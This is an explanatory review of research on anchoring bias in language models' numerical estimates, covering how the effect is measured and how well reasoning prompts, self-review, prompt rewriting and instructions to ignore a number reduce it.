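# Techniques for reducing anchoring in language models' numerical judgments

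## What is anchoring in a language model's answers, and how is a reduction measured?

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to move towards a number the judge has just seen, whether or not that number is relevant. Psychologists first studied it in people. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, a wheel of fortune produced a number. Participants judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then guessed the actual percentage. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) recount in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that participants given a low number guessed substantially lower than those given a high one.

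Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a similar pattern. The anchor is the number that draws the model's answer toward it, and it can appear in the prompt (the text the model receives) as a forecast, an asking price or a remark about something unrelated. Researchers have tried to weaken this effect by having models write out their reasoning, check a first answer, disregard the anchor or weigh it against an opposite one, and by training the models differently. Whether any of these methods works depends on how researchers measure the effect, and the measures in use are more complicated than they look.

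### One question, two anchors

One question in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) is what the temperature will be in Ottawa at 1 pm this Sunday, given that it was 68°F at the same time last Sunday. One version of the prompt adds an expert's prediction of 76°F, the high anchor, and another adds a prediction of 60°F, the low anchor. The answer to another version, which has no prediction, is the unanchored baseline. "Unanchored" means only that the prediction is missing, since the prompt still includes last Sunday's temperature, and the reported baseline answer is exactly 68°F.

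Lou and Sun put the question to three models from OpenAI. The anchoring shift is the difference between a model's answers under the high anchor and under the low one. The anchors lie 16°F apart, so dividing the shift by 16 gives the anchoring index:

| Model | Mean anchoring shift | Index (shift ÷ 16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.80°F | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 12.69°F | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 15.33°F | 0.96 |

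GPT-4o's answer moved almost as far as the prediction did. The Ottawa example is extreme, though, since Lou and Sun report an average anchoring index of 0.45 for GPT-4.

The general formula comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), and it uses medians so that a few wild answers do not distort the result:

> anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

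The anchoring index can be read as the share of an answer that comes from the anchor. Suppose the model mixes its own estimate *e* with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight *w* and its own estimate the weight 1 − *w*. Its answer is then (1 − *w*)*e* + *wH* under a high anchor *H* and (1 − *w*)*e* + *wL* under a low anchor *L*. The difference between the two answers is *w*(*H* − *L*), and dividing it by the distance between the anchors, *H* − *L*, gives the index, *w*. On this simplified account, an index of 0 means the anchor has no pull, and an index of 1 means the answer is the anchor itself. People usually score about 0.4 to 0.6.

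Because *e* drops out, the index does not depend on how accurate the model's own estimate is, and it does not show which anchor shifted the answer. If a model answered 76 under the high anchor and 68 under the low one, its index would be 0.5, but the baseline of 68 would be needed to show that only the high anchor had shifted its answer.

### Anchors that might be evidence

Yasseri and Reher (2019) devised the Ottawa question and 61 others for *Fooling with facts*, their study of people playing *Play the Future*, a mobile game about predicting everyday outcomes. Players saw one free hint and could unlock a second, which gave some players a high number and others a low one. In 42 of the questions, the second hint was a true figure, such as a share's highest or lowest price on a recent day. In 12, including the Ottawa question, it was a prediction that Yasseri and Reher had made up and attributed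 to the game's team. In the remaining 8, the first hint was irrelevant.

Lou and Sun reused all 62 questions and ran each version 30 times at temperature 0.8 (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words). They tested their techniques for reducing the shift on the 12 questions with expert predictions, so the results for those techniques concern anchors that the prompt presents as an expert's view.

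That is an informative anchor, a number presented as evidence. An irrelevant anchor, such as the result of a slot machine, has no bearing on the question, so any pull is a mistake. With an informative anchor, it is hard to say how much pull is too much. Someone who trusts the person making the prediction and cannot look up the forecast should answer close to 76 in one version and close to 60 in the other. GPT-4o's 0.96 is what one would expect from such a person. The Ottawa predictions were worthless, since they were last week's reading plus and minus 8 degrees, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. Yasseri and Reher acknowledge the same problem with their own human results, citing earlier psychologists who argued that the evidence for anchoring is strongest when the number is uninformative, because then nobody has a rational reason to follow it. A technique that lowers the index on expert-prediction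 questions may therefore be correcting a bias, or it may be making the model ignore evidence it had reason to use.

None of the 62 questions varies an irrelevant number to see how the answer changes, not even the 8 whose first hint is irrelevant. One of those 8 asks how many upvotes the latest post in a Reddit forum about UFOs will receive. The free hint, that the forum has 101,000 subscribers, is useless, but everyone gets the same one. The high and low anchors do differ, but they are the largest and smallest upvote counts among the last ten posts, 107 and 0, which are good evidence for the answer.

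Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates the two kinds of anchor by keeping the numbers fixed and changing only the story about them. Each question has a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition the number is the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other the same number comes from a "reliable reference source". Jhang computes an index for each condition and subtracts the first from the second, which shows how far the model distinguishes a source from a dice roll. (The index here uses logarithms of answers and anchors, so that it compares ratios instead of differences, and its values are not strictly interchangeable with those of the ordinary formula.)

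When asked for a single direct answer, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had an average anchoring index of about 0.946, meaning its answers followed the anchor almost completely. The larger gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, averaged 0.039. A technique that appears to work well on models like Qwen3-8B therefore has very little anchoring to remove from models like gpt-oss-120b.

### Two ways of showing the number

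Lou and Sun gave their models the anchor as a hint alongside the question. Most other experiments use one of two formats from psychology. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of questions that includes both formats.

In the two-step format, the model is first asked a comparison question, such as whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2500, and may reply only with "Higher" or "Lower". It is then asked how many fjords there are, without the comparison, and must give a number. The first exchange stays in view, so the model reads both the anchor and its own answer before it estimates. Tversky and Kahneman used this format with their wheel of fortune, and Jacowitz and Kahneman later built their method of measuring anchoring on it.

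The other format, which Huang and colleagues take from Wilson and colleagues, has one step, in which the question directly follows a sentence with an irrelevant number. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" precedes a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms, and a sentence saying that a drawer holds 939 socks precedes a question about how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest.

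The one-step and two-step formats do not correspond to the two kinds of anchor. The one-step format uses irrelevant numbers, but a two-step anchor may or may not be informative. A question such as "higher or lower than 2500?" offers no evidence, yet it implies that 2500 is a sensible figure to ask about. In SynAnchors that implication is correct, because the two-step anchors lie between half and twice the true value. For example, the world's avocado crop uses 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A model that could not estimate the answer would do rather well by staying near whichever anchor it saw. Jhang's random numbers also came with a higher-or-lower question, so in that case the two-step anchor was openly irrelevant.

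SynAnchors has 60 two-step questions and 40 one-step questions. Huang and colleagues generated candidate questions with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to reason at length before it answers. Human annotators then kept questions with answers that they could verify and that models were unlikely to have memorised. For example, a question could ask how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, but not how tall it is. Some two-step questions have no factual answer, such as how much one would pay for a cinema ticket. When Jhang reused the set, only 36 of the 60 two-step questions met the requirement of a standalone, positive, factual answer.

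Huang and colleagues ran each two-step question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low anchor. They ran each one-step question 100 times with the irrelevant number and 100 times without it. They measured eleven models this way and tested techniques for reducing the shift on two of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small by 2026 standards. Without any of these techniques, Llama had an average index of 0.394 on the two-step questions and Qwen had 0.463.

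### R-Error and the cut-offs

The one-step questions have a single anchor, so there is no high answer to set against a low one. Huang and colleagues pair each answer given with the irrelevant number with an answer given without it, and compute the relative error, or R-Error:

> R-Error = mean of |answer with the number − answer without it| ÷ answer without it

An R-Error of 0.2 means that the two answers differ by a fifth on average.

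They count a two-step question as anchored if a t-test gives p below 0.05 for the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers and the index is above 0.4, the bottom of the human range. A one-step question counts as anchored if p is below 0.05 and the R-Error is above 0.2. The main result for a model is the share of questions that count as anchored.

The anchored share changes only when a question's index crosses the threshold. Lowering a question's index from 0.41 to 0.39 would therefore reduce the share, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.45 would not. The published figures contain milder cases of both kinds. When Huang and colleagues told Llama to think carefully, its average index on the two-step questions fell from 0.394 to 0.368, but the anchored share stayed at 38.3%, or 23 questions out of 60. After they fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further on a small set of examples), its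 anchored share on the one-step questions fell from 35.0% to 27.5%, a difference of three questions out of 40, but its average R-Error worsened from 0.233 to 0.252.

Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each question's index before averaging, because a few were negative, meaning the answer was higher under the low anchor. A technique that overcorrected from 0.3 to −0.3 would therefore seem to have had no effect. They also cap each index and each R-Error at 1.0, so the averages don't show any improvement above that level.

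Another problem with R-Error is that it counts movement in any direction, not only *towards* the anchor. If a model's answer is 400 billion trees without the socks and 300 billion with them, it has moved away from 939, but the R-Error is still 0.25. Randomness also raises R-Error. Imagine a model that answers 300 half the time and 500 half the time, whatever number comes first. A quarter of the pairs will go from 300 to 500 (a relative change of 0.67), a quarter from 500 to 300 (0.4), and the rest will match. The mean is about 0.27, which is above the cut-off even though the anchor has no influence. The t-test should usually stop such a question from counting as anchored, since the average answer is the same in both conditions. The question still raises the average R-Error, which includes every question with enough usable answers.

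The two cut-offs also represent different amounts of pull. In the mixing picture used above, an anchor *A* with weight *w* changes the model's own estimate *e* by a proportion *w* × |*A* − *e*| ÷ *e*. With the true value as *e*, an R-Error of 0.2 requires a weight of about 0.14 for the Amazon trees (390 billion, with an anchor of 939 billion) and about 0.006 for the Eiffel Tower's shrinkage (15 cm, with an anchor of 514 cm). The two-step questions require a weight of 0.4. A reduction in R-Error and a reduction in the index are therefore different findings, and comparing their sizes makes little sense.

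Choices like these can determine an experiment's apparent result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines nine models with different prompts, anchor distances, ways of delivering the anchor and rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of nominally the same anchoring test.

### A smaller shift is not yet a better answer

It was 84°F in Ottawa that Sunday, so the high anchor of 76 was closer to the truth than last week's 68. A model that copied whichever prediction it saw would have been off by 8 degrees under the high anchor and 24 under the low one, an average of 16. A model that ignored both predictions and always answered 68 would also have been off by 16 degrees on average, even though its index is 0 and the first model's is 1.

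This happens because the true value lay outside the two anchors. When it lies between them, as in SynAnchors' published examples and by construction in Jhang's questions, a model with a decent estimate of its own becomes more accurate by keeping to it, but a model with a poor estimate may not. On the avocado question, a model that always answered 20 billion cubic metres would have an index of 0 and an error of 13.1, while a model that repeated the anchors would be wrong by less than 4 each time. The index measures consistency, not accuracy, so any claim that a technique improves a model's judgment also needs the error against the true value, before and after.

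*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that real models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance depends on how strongly a model favors its current answer, not on whether that answer is right.

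A low index can also be uninformative because a model that can recall the true value doesn't need the anchor. Its index of nearly zero on such a question doesn't show how it would respond to a number it could not check. Jhang screened a small development set of questions before the main experiment, and a check for answers the model already knew flagged three of the six configurations, one running GPT-6.1 Sol and two running Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang therefore reported their anchoring results descriptively instead of as formal tests.

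## Does asking a model to reason step by step, or to review its answer, reduce the shift?

Asking a model to reason step by step or review its answer did not reduce the shift in most published tests, and in several it made the shift larger. The best result comes from a two-part prompt that Huang and colleagues tried on two small models. It lowered the average anchoring index on two-step questions in both models, but more one-step questions, where the anchor is irrelevant, counted as anchored with the prompt than without it.

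There was good reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to reduce the shift more than it did. A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on all the text before it. A model that must reply with a bare number has only the prompt to go on, including the anchor. If it first writes a few sentences of reasoning, it can use those too, and they may contain a sensible estimate that doesn't depend on the anchor. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, makes models more accurate on many multi-step problems. But the reasoning can also repeat the anchor. If a model begins its reasoning about Ottawa's weather by writing that an expert expects 76°F, the anchor appears twice in the text its answer is based on.

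### Before the answer, or after it

Two of the prompts in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* have the model reason before it answers. One is chain-of-thought prompting. The other, "thoughts of principles", has the model state the general principles behind an estimate before it works on the specific case. For the Ottawa question, a principle might be that one week's temperature is a fair guide to the next. Lou and Sun added each technique to a standard prompt that tells the model to make "an educated guess based on the provided information", wording they chose because the models sometimes refused to predict anything. That information includes the anchor, which is the expert's prediction, so the instruction encourages the model to reason from the anchor.

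Huang and colleagues tried a much lighter prompt, "Interpret the question carefully and think cautiously." Their standing instructions also told the models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left almost no room to write out any reasoning. The prompt therefore tested the effect of encouraging models to think carefully more than the effect of reasoning itself.

Researchers also tried giving the model a relevant fact that does not reveal the answer. For a question about how many billion pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year, the fact was that the UK has about 27.8 million households. A model could guess the number of pieces per household and multiply.

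Other prompts are used after the model has answered. Lou and Sun tested self-reflection, in which the model reviews its reasoning and corrects it. Huang and colleagues' "self-improving" method adds a turn in which the model is given its previous answer and the request "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer." The weakness of any such review is that the first answer is already anchored. If the model copied an expert's prediction of 76, that number now appears in the conversation both as the expert's view and as the model's own.

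### Expert predictions, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Lou and Sun tested their prompts on the 12 questions with expert predictions, where anchoring was strongest. They report the shift on each question but no overall figure for each prompt. The averages below are calculated from their results by dividing each question's shift by the distance between its two anchors, then averaging over the 12 questions. These averages use mean answers, whereas the standard anchoring index uses medians.

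| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No technique | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Self-reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Without any technique, GPT-4o's answers shifted by 78% of the distance between the predictions, and chain-of-thought prompting raised this to 89%. Reflection left the shift about the same for both models.

On the Ottawa question, the chain-of-thought, principles and reflection prompts all made GPT-4 follow the prediction more closely. With anchors 16°F apart, its shift was 12.69°F without these prompts, 15.00°F with chain-of-thought, 15.50°F with principles and 14.96°F with reflection. With chain-of-thought prompting, its answers averaged 75.73°F after the prediction of 76°F and 60.90°F after the prediction of 60°F.

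Chain-of-thought prompting fails most clearly on question 5 in Lou and Sun, where the anchors are 4 units apart and GPT-4 answers 10.00 without an anchor. GPT-4o's shift rose from 2.38 without any technique to 4.79 with chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-4's rose from 2.03 to 4.79, so both models' answers ended up further apart than the anchors. At least one answer must have landed outside the range between the anchors, which could not happen if the models were copying the predictions used as anchors or compromising between them and their own estimates. Perhaps the models took the prediction as a sign that the figure was rising or falling and projected further in that direction, but the averages are not enough to confirm that.

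The best single improvement was on question 6, where reflection cut GPT-4o's shift from 150,000, the full distance between the anchors, to 89,414. The same prompt barely reduced GPT-4's shift on that question, from 150,000 to 146,349.

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced GPT-4's shift on eight of the 12 questions, but the average still rose slightly because of large increases on question 5 and a few others. Without question 5, GPT-4's average would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.86, while GPT-4o's would still have risen from 0.80 to 0.86. GPT-4o's shift grew on seven questions and shrank on only three. Overall, chain-of-thought prompting had no dependable effect on GPT-4 and probably increased GPT-4o's shift.

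The evidence supports only a tentative answer, because Lou and Sun tested whether a shift existed under each prompt, not whether the prompt changed it. Their p-values compare the answers under one anchor with those under the other. Of the 72 comparisons across both models and the three prompts, 71 are significant at the 0.05 level. The exception is GPT-4 with the principles prompt on question 9, where the answers still moved by 64% of the distance between the anchors but varied so much that p was 0.056. The data support Lou and Sun's conclusion that none of the prompts is enough to remove anchoring, but 12 items and two models can't settle whether any of them reduces it slightly.

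These results can also be interpreted as reasonable behavior. A model that reasons carefully about an informative anchor may decide that the expert's prediction is the best evidence it has, and so follow it more closely. Tests with irrelevant numbers therefore matter more.

Lou and Sun report that an earlier study by Jeremy Nguyen also found chain-of-thought prompting unreliable. On five financial questions, it did not reduce anchoring consistently across models.

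### Irrelevant numbers, and two small models

Huang and colleagues tested their prompts on the two-step and one-step questions in SynAnchors, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Llama" in the table) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ("Qwen"). The table gives the average anchoring index for the two-step questions and the share of each type that counted as anchored.

| Prompt | Llama: index | Llama: two-step | Llama: one-step | Qwen: index | Qwen: two-step | Qwen: one-step |
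| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No technique | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 0.368 | 38.3% | 34.3% | 0.470 | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 0.410 | 43.3% | 62.2% | 0.418 | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Self-improving | 0.368 | 36.7% | 41.0% | 0.557 | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Anti-DP | 0.305 | 19.0% | 33.3% | 0.344 | 34.5% | 50.0% |

All four prompts raised the anchored share in both models on the one-step questions, where following the anchor is plainly an error.

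The extra review turn had opposite effects on the two models' answers to two-step questions. Llama's index fell slightly, from 0.394 to 0.368. Qwen's rose from 0.463 to 0.557, and its number of anchored questions rose from 26 to 33 out of 60. The request for "a more accurate answer" implies that something was wrong, but it gives the model no new information and no hint about what the error was.

Background facts did the most harm, but only to Llama on the one-step questions. Its anchored share there more than doubled, from 29.0% to 62.2%, and its average R-Error rose from 0.270 to 0.447. The cause may be that the facts contain numbers, so a model that reads about 27.8 million households and an unrelated slot-machine result has two figures to work with, and a small model may combine them badly. Alternatively, the extra calculation may make answers vary more from run to run, which also raises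 R-Error.

Huang and colleagues describe adding the background fact to the prompt but do not specify whether they did so both with and without the irrelevant number. If they added it only with the number, R-Error would include the fact's effect in its measure of anchoring, and a fact that improved the estimates would look harmful.

The "think carefully" prompt had little effect on the two-step questions, as one might expect when the model still has to reply with little more than a number. With the prompt, average R-Error rose from 0.270 to 0.286 in Llama and from 0.233 to 0.312 in Qwen.

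### The prompt that helped on two-step questions

Huang and colleagues based their most successful prompt on dual-process theory, the idea in psychology that people make fast, automatic judgments and can then correct them with slower, deliberate thought. The prompt, which they call Anti-DP (for "anti-dual-process"), is meant to push the model towards something like this slower thought.

The method adds two stages after the ordinary conversation about the question. In the first, the model must identify its own criteria for an answer before accepting "any given initial reference value". It considers how it would judge the matter without such a value and what objective standards exist outside the question, then rethinks its answer using those criteria. It may write up to 128 tokens at this stage. In the second stage, the model receives a separate request for a more accurate answer based on those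 thoughts.

Unlike the "think carefully" prompt, Anti-DP gives the model space to write something down, and unlike the self-improving turn, it tells the model what to review. It also directs the model's attention to the reference value and tells it to reason as if the value were missing, which chain-of-thought prompting usually does not do, so it is partly an instruction to disregard the anchor. Huang and colleagues did not test these ingredients separately, so it is unclear whether the written reasoning, the warning about reference values or the second request for an answer reduced the shift.

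On Llama, the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7%. All of the improvement came from the two-step questions, where the percentages correspond to a fall from 23 anchored questions out of 60 to 11 out of 58. (A question is left out of the count when a model gives too few usable answers.) On the one-step questions, the count rose from 11 out of 38 to 13 out of 39, although the average R-Error fell slightly, from 0.270 to 0.250.

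Qwen's total barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.8%, because the two-step count fell from 26 to 20 while the one-step count rose from 14 to 20. The average R-Error on the one-step questions also rose, from 0.233 to 0.315.

The wording may explain why the prompt suits one format better than the other. A two-step question contains a reference value, such as the 2500 in "higher or lower than 2500?", so the advice to set it aside applies directly. In the one-step questions, the number appears in a remark about socks and doesn't look like a reference value for the answer. A model that looks for one may give the irrelevant number more attention than it otherwise would. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by rewriting the prompt to mention irrelevant figures.

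Huang and colleagues interpret the results as support for the view that explicit reasoning reduces anchoring. Their data fit that view for two-step questions but contradict it for Qwen's one-step questions. Two models that disagree are too few to show which pattern is typical. Both are also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and date from 2024. Larger models write better reasoning, which could make the prompt more effective. But they also showed less anchoring to begin with in the same study. GPT-4o's total was 27.3% with no technique, close to what Llama reached with Anti-DP. The prompt might have little anchoring to remove in larger models, or might repeat what they already do. Huang and colleagues also measured how much the anchors shifted the estimates, not how far the estimates were from the true values, so even Llama's improvement does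 not show that its estimates became more accurate.

### When the anchor is an earlier grade

Companies now use language models to grade text written by other models (LLM-as-a-judge). The grader often sees the score that an earlier version of the text received, which can act as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether step-by-step analysis reduces the anchor's effect on the grade.

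Kapetanovic and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade one fixed summary on a scale from 0 to 5. In the plain condition, the prompt contained only the task, the summary and the grading criteria. In the anchored condition, it also contained a note that this was a second attempt with a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The prior scores were unrelated to the summary's quality, but the prompt presented them as genuine. The researchers made 100 calls in the plain condition and 100 at each prior score, then repeated the procedure with an instruction to analyse the summary criterion by criterion, with evidence, before scoring it.

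| Instruction | Average grade, no prior score | Average grade, prior score shown | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

With the step-by-step instruction, the drop in the grade grew by almost half, and the 95% intervals around the two differences do not overlap. The table shows that the growth came from the grade GPT-4.1 gave when no prior score was present, which improved with the instruction. The grade it gave when the low score was present stayed practically the same.

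The anchored prompt also labels the text as a revision, so this difference isn't purely the effect of a number. A second measure, closer to the anchoring index, is how much the grade rises with the prior score across the anchored prompts. Only the prior score changes among these prompts, so this rate reflects the effect of the number itself. Each extra point in the prior score added 0.267 to the grade with the standard instruction and 0.506 with step-by-step analysis. By this measure, step-by-step analysis nearly doubled the number's effect, and it used 17.7% more tokens per call.

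The experiment covers one summary and one model, a fixed pair that Kapetanovic and colleagues chose for testing remedies. Even the standard reply included a short rationale, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare reasoning with no reasoning.

Results were more mixed for labels than for scores. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three classes (compliant, drifting from their approved purpose, or prohibited), sometimes after seeing a wrong label from an earlier classifier. The earlier classifier had mislabeled all 222 messages in one group. Without step-by-step analysis, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. With the analysis, it corrected 36.9% and 22.5%, respectively. Reasoning doubled the number of corrections when the model saw the wrong label, but the label still prevented a large share of them.

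Step-by-step analysis did not clearly help on 219 messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a made-up wrong label for these messages, and its accuracy dropped by 7.8 percentage points with the standard instruction and by 5.5 with step-by-step analysis. The interval for the difference between these drops is −4.1 to 8.2 points, so the analysis may have reduced the drop, increased it or had no effect. When GPT-4.1 saw no wrong label, the analysis lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0%, a bigger loss than the wrong label had caused. Perhaps reasoning made GPT-4.1 disagree with the old classifier more often, which would help on messages the classifier got wrong and hurt on those it got right.

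### Restating the numbers

One very short way for a model to write before answering is to repeat the numbers it has read. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this as part of a larger study of how long models reason. Most of the seven models were more recent than GPT-4o, and they included GPT-5.1, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

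The questions were five short scenarios about business decisions, each with one version that contained an anchor and one that did not. Models chose an answer from a numbered scale. Kraishan scored anchoring as the difference between the average choices in the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. The average score was 0.163, or about one step on a seven-option scale.

Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score on all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average. That is about a tenth of the original effect, or roughly one-seventh of a step on an eleven-option scale. The effect shrank in five of the seven models and grew in DeepSeek-V3.

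The p-value for the reduction is 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five scenarios, a sign test, which counts only how many scenarios improved, cannot give a p-value below 0.063, even if all five improve. Kraishan therefore treats the instruction as an easy remedy worth testing, not an established one. Even if a larger study confirmed the reduction, nine-tenths of the anchoring would remain. It is also unclear why restating the anchor would weaken its effect, since this puts the number into the text a second time, just before the answer.

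### Having the model diagnose the prompt first

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD), in which the model edits the prompt. The techniques described so far leave the anchor in the prompt and try to change what the model does with it.

The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether each one could bias the answer. If any could, it identifies the kind of bias, rewrites the prompt to remove it, and repeats the process on the new version. When it finds nothing more to fix, it answers the edited question.

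Lyu and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on anchoring, because they did not test numerical anchors. They used yes-or-no and two-way classification tasks in finance, medicine and law, and added sentences that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. One sentence claimed that most people favour the wrong option, and another that it is the answer to 70% of the questions. A third threatened severe punishment if the model chose the correct option in error. Some prompts combined several of these sentences. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over all the biased prompts. In Reflexion, the model writes feedback on its own attempt and tries again. The "one rewrite" column shows a method from earlier work by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues, in which the model rewrites its own prompt once without a diagnosis.

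| Model and field | No technique | Chain-of-thought | Reflexion | One rewrite | SACD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, finance | 49.4 | 62.2 | 44.8 | 62.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-3.5, medicine | 26.9 | 39.0 | 16.2 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5, law | 55.8 | 69.5 | 51.5 | 48.3 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o, finance | 61.5 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 32.3 | 49.6 | 39.5 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
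| GPT-4o, law | 50.0 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 90.8 | 94.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting did better here than against numerical anchors. With the two Llama models included, it raised average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of model and field that Lyu and colleagues tested. Review was less reliable. It raised accuracy for GPT-4o in all three fields but lowered it for GPT-3.5 in all three, and it lowered accuracy in seven of the 12 combinations overall. Lyu and colleagues attribute the losses to bias in the feedback itself, a weakness that also affects a model reviewing an anchored number.

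Editing the prompt beat both step-by-step reasoning and self-review by a wide margin. With GPT-4o, most of the gain came from a single rewrite, and the steps that find and name the bias added only about three points. Those steps mattered much more for the weaker GPT-3.5, whose score on the finance task fell from 85.3% to 62.1% when Lyu and colleagues removed them. Most of the improvement came in the first round of editing, and later rounds added 2.7 to 9 points for GPT-3.5.

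With this method, a model can delete an irrelevant anchor, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", leaving the unanchored question. The model first has to recognise that the sentence is irrelevant, which may be easy with a slot machine and harder with a remark that sounds related to the question. The method is more awkward to apply to the two-step format, because the anchor is part of the comparison question and the model has to drop that whole question to remove it.

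Removing an anchor is harder to justify when the anchor may be informative. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, every added sentence pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting it could only help. An expert's forecast might be right, so a model that removes it to avoid bias will have a smaller anchoring shift but may also lose the best evidence in the prompt.

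## Does telling a model to ignore the number work?

Telling a model to ignore a number has not worked reliably. When Jeremy Nguyen tried it on financial questions, the results varied by model. Lou and Sun found that it barely changed the average shift in GPT-4's answers and increased the shift in GPT-4o's. Warnings about bias worked better in a 2026 experiment, but it used yes-or-no questions, where a warning can give away the answer. The dependable method is to keep the number from the model, but this is not always possible, and the model loses any useful information the number contained.

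### Instructions to ignore an expert

Nguyen's experiment, published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* in 2024, seems to be the first test of such an instruction on a language model. It used five questions and compared chain-of-thought prompting with an instruction called "ignore previous". According to *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, neither reduced anchoring consistently across models. With only five questions, it is hard to tell whether the differences between models were real or due to chance.

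Lou and Sun tested an "ignore" prompt on their 12 questions with expert predictions. The averages below are calculated the same way as those for their other prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No technique | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Compared with using no technique, the prompt did not change how closely GPT-4 followed the expert, and it made GPT-4o follow them more closely. It reduced the shift on question 12, but larger shifts on other questions cancelled out that reduction.

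Lou and Sun's published "ignore" prompt also asks the model to state general principles before it answers. If they ran that prompt, it should be compared with the principles prompt, and the instruction to ignore the expert then accounts for a drop of 0.03 in GPT-4 and a rise of 0.03 in GPT-4o. Differences that small, in opposite directions and over 12 questions, are not evidence that the instruction had any effect. Most of GPT-4o's apparent deterioration appeared with the principles prompt alone.

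The prompt also calls the number an expert's answer. This identifies the number to ignore, so a vague instruction can't explain the failure, but it also gives the model a reason to follow the number. The standard prompt's instruction to use the information provided conflicts with the instruction to ignore the number, so a model that kept following the expert may have been resolving that conflict. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would ignore a number that came from a slot machine if nothing else in the prompt favored using it.

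A cleaner experiment would change only the instruction. Jhang designed one for hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning that it happened. The model learns how a short story turned out, then estimates how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Only one of two prompt versions tells it to set the outcome aside, so the difference between the answers isolates the effect of the instruction. The same design would work for anchoring. Each question would need a high and a low anchor, each with and without the instruction, plus a baseline with no anchor.

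### Pretending not to know

Telling a model to ignore a number means asking for the answer it would have given had it not seen the number. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They did not use numerical anchors, but unlike the anchoring studies, they directly compared each answer with the one the model gave when it actually lacked the information.

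Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios that each required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a ninth, "blinded" version that mentioned neither. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Huang and colleagues also used, and measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no" in logits (the logarithm of the odds). A change of 1.34 logits would take a model from even odds to a 79% chance of "yes".

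The table shows the average distance between a model's answer to the full scenario and its answer to the blinded one. If the instructions worked, the distance would shrink towards zero.

| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without seeing the number. The most explicit request to simulate ignorance moved them furthest, to more than twice the original distance for GPT-4.1 and four times for Qwen.

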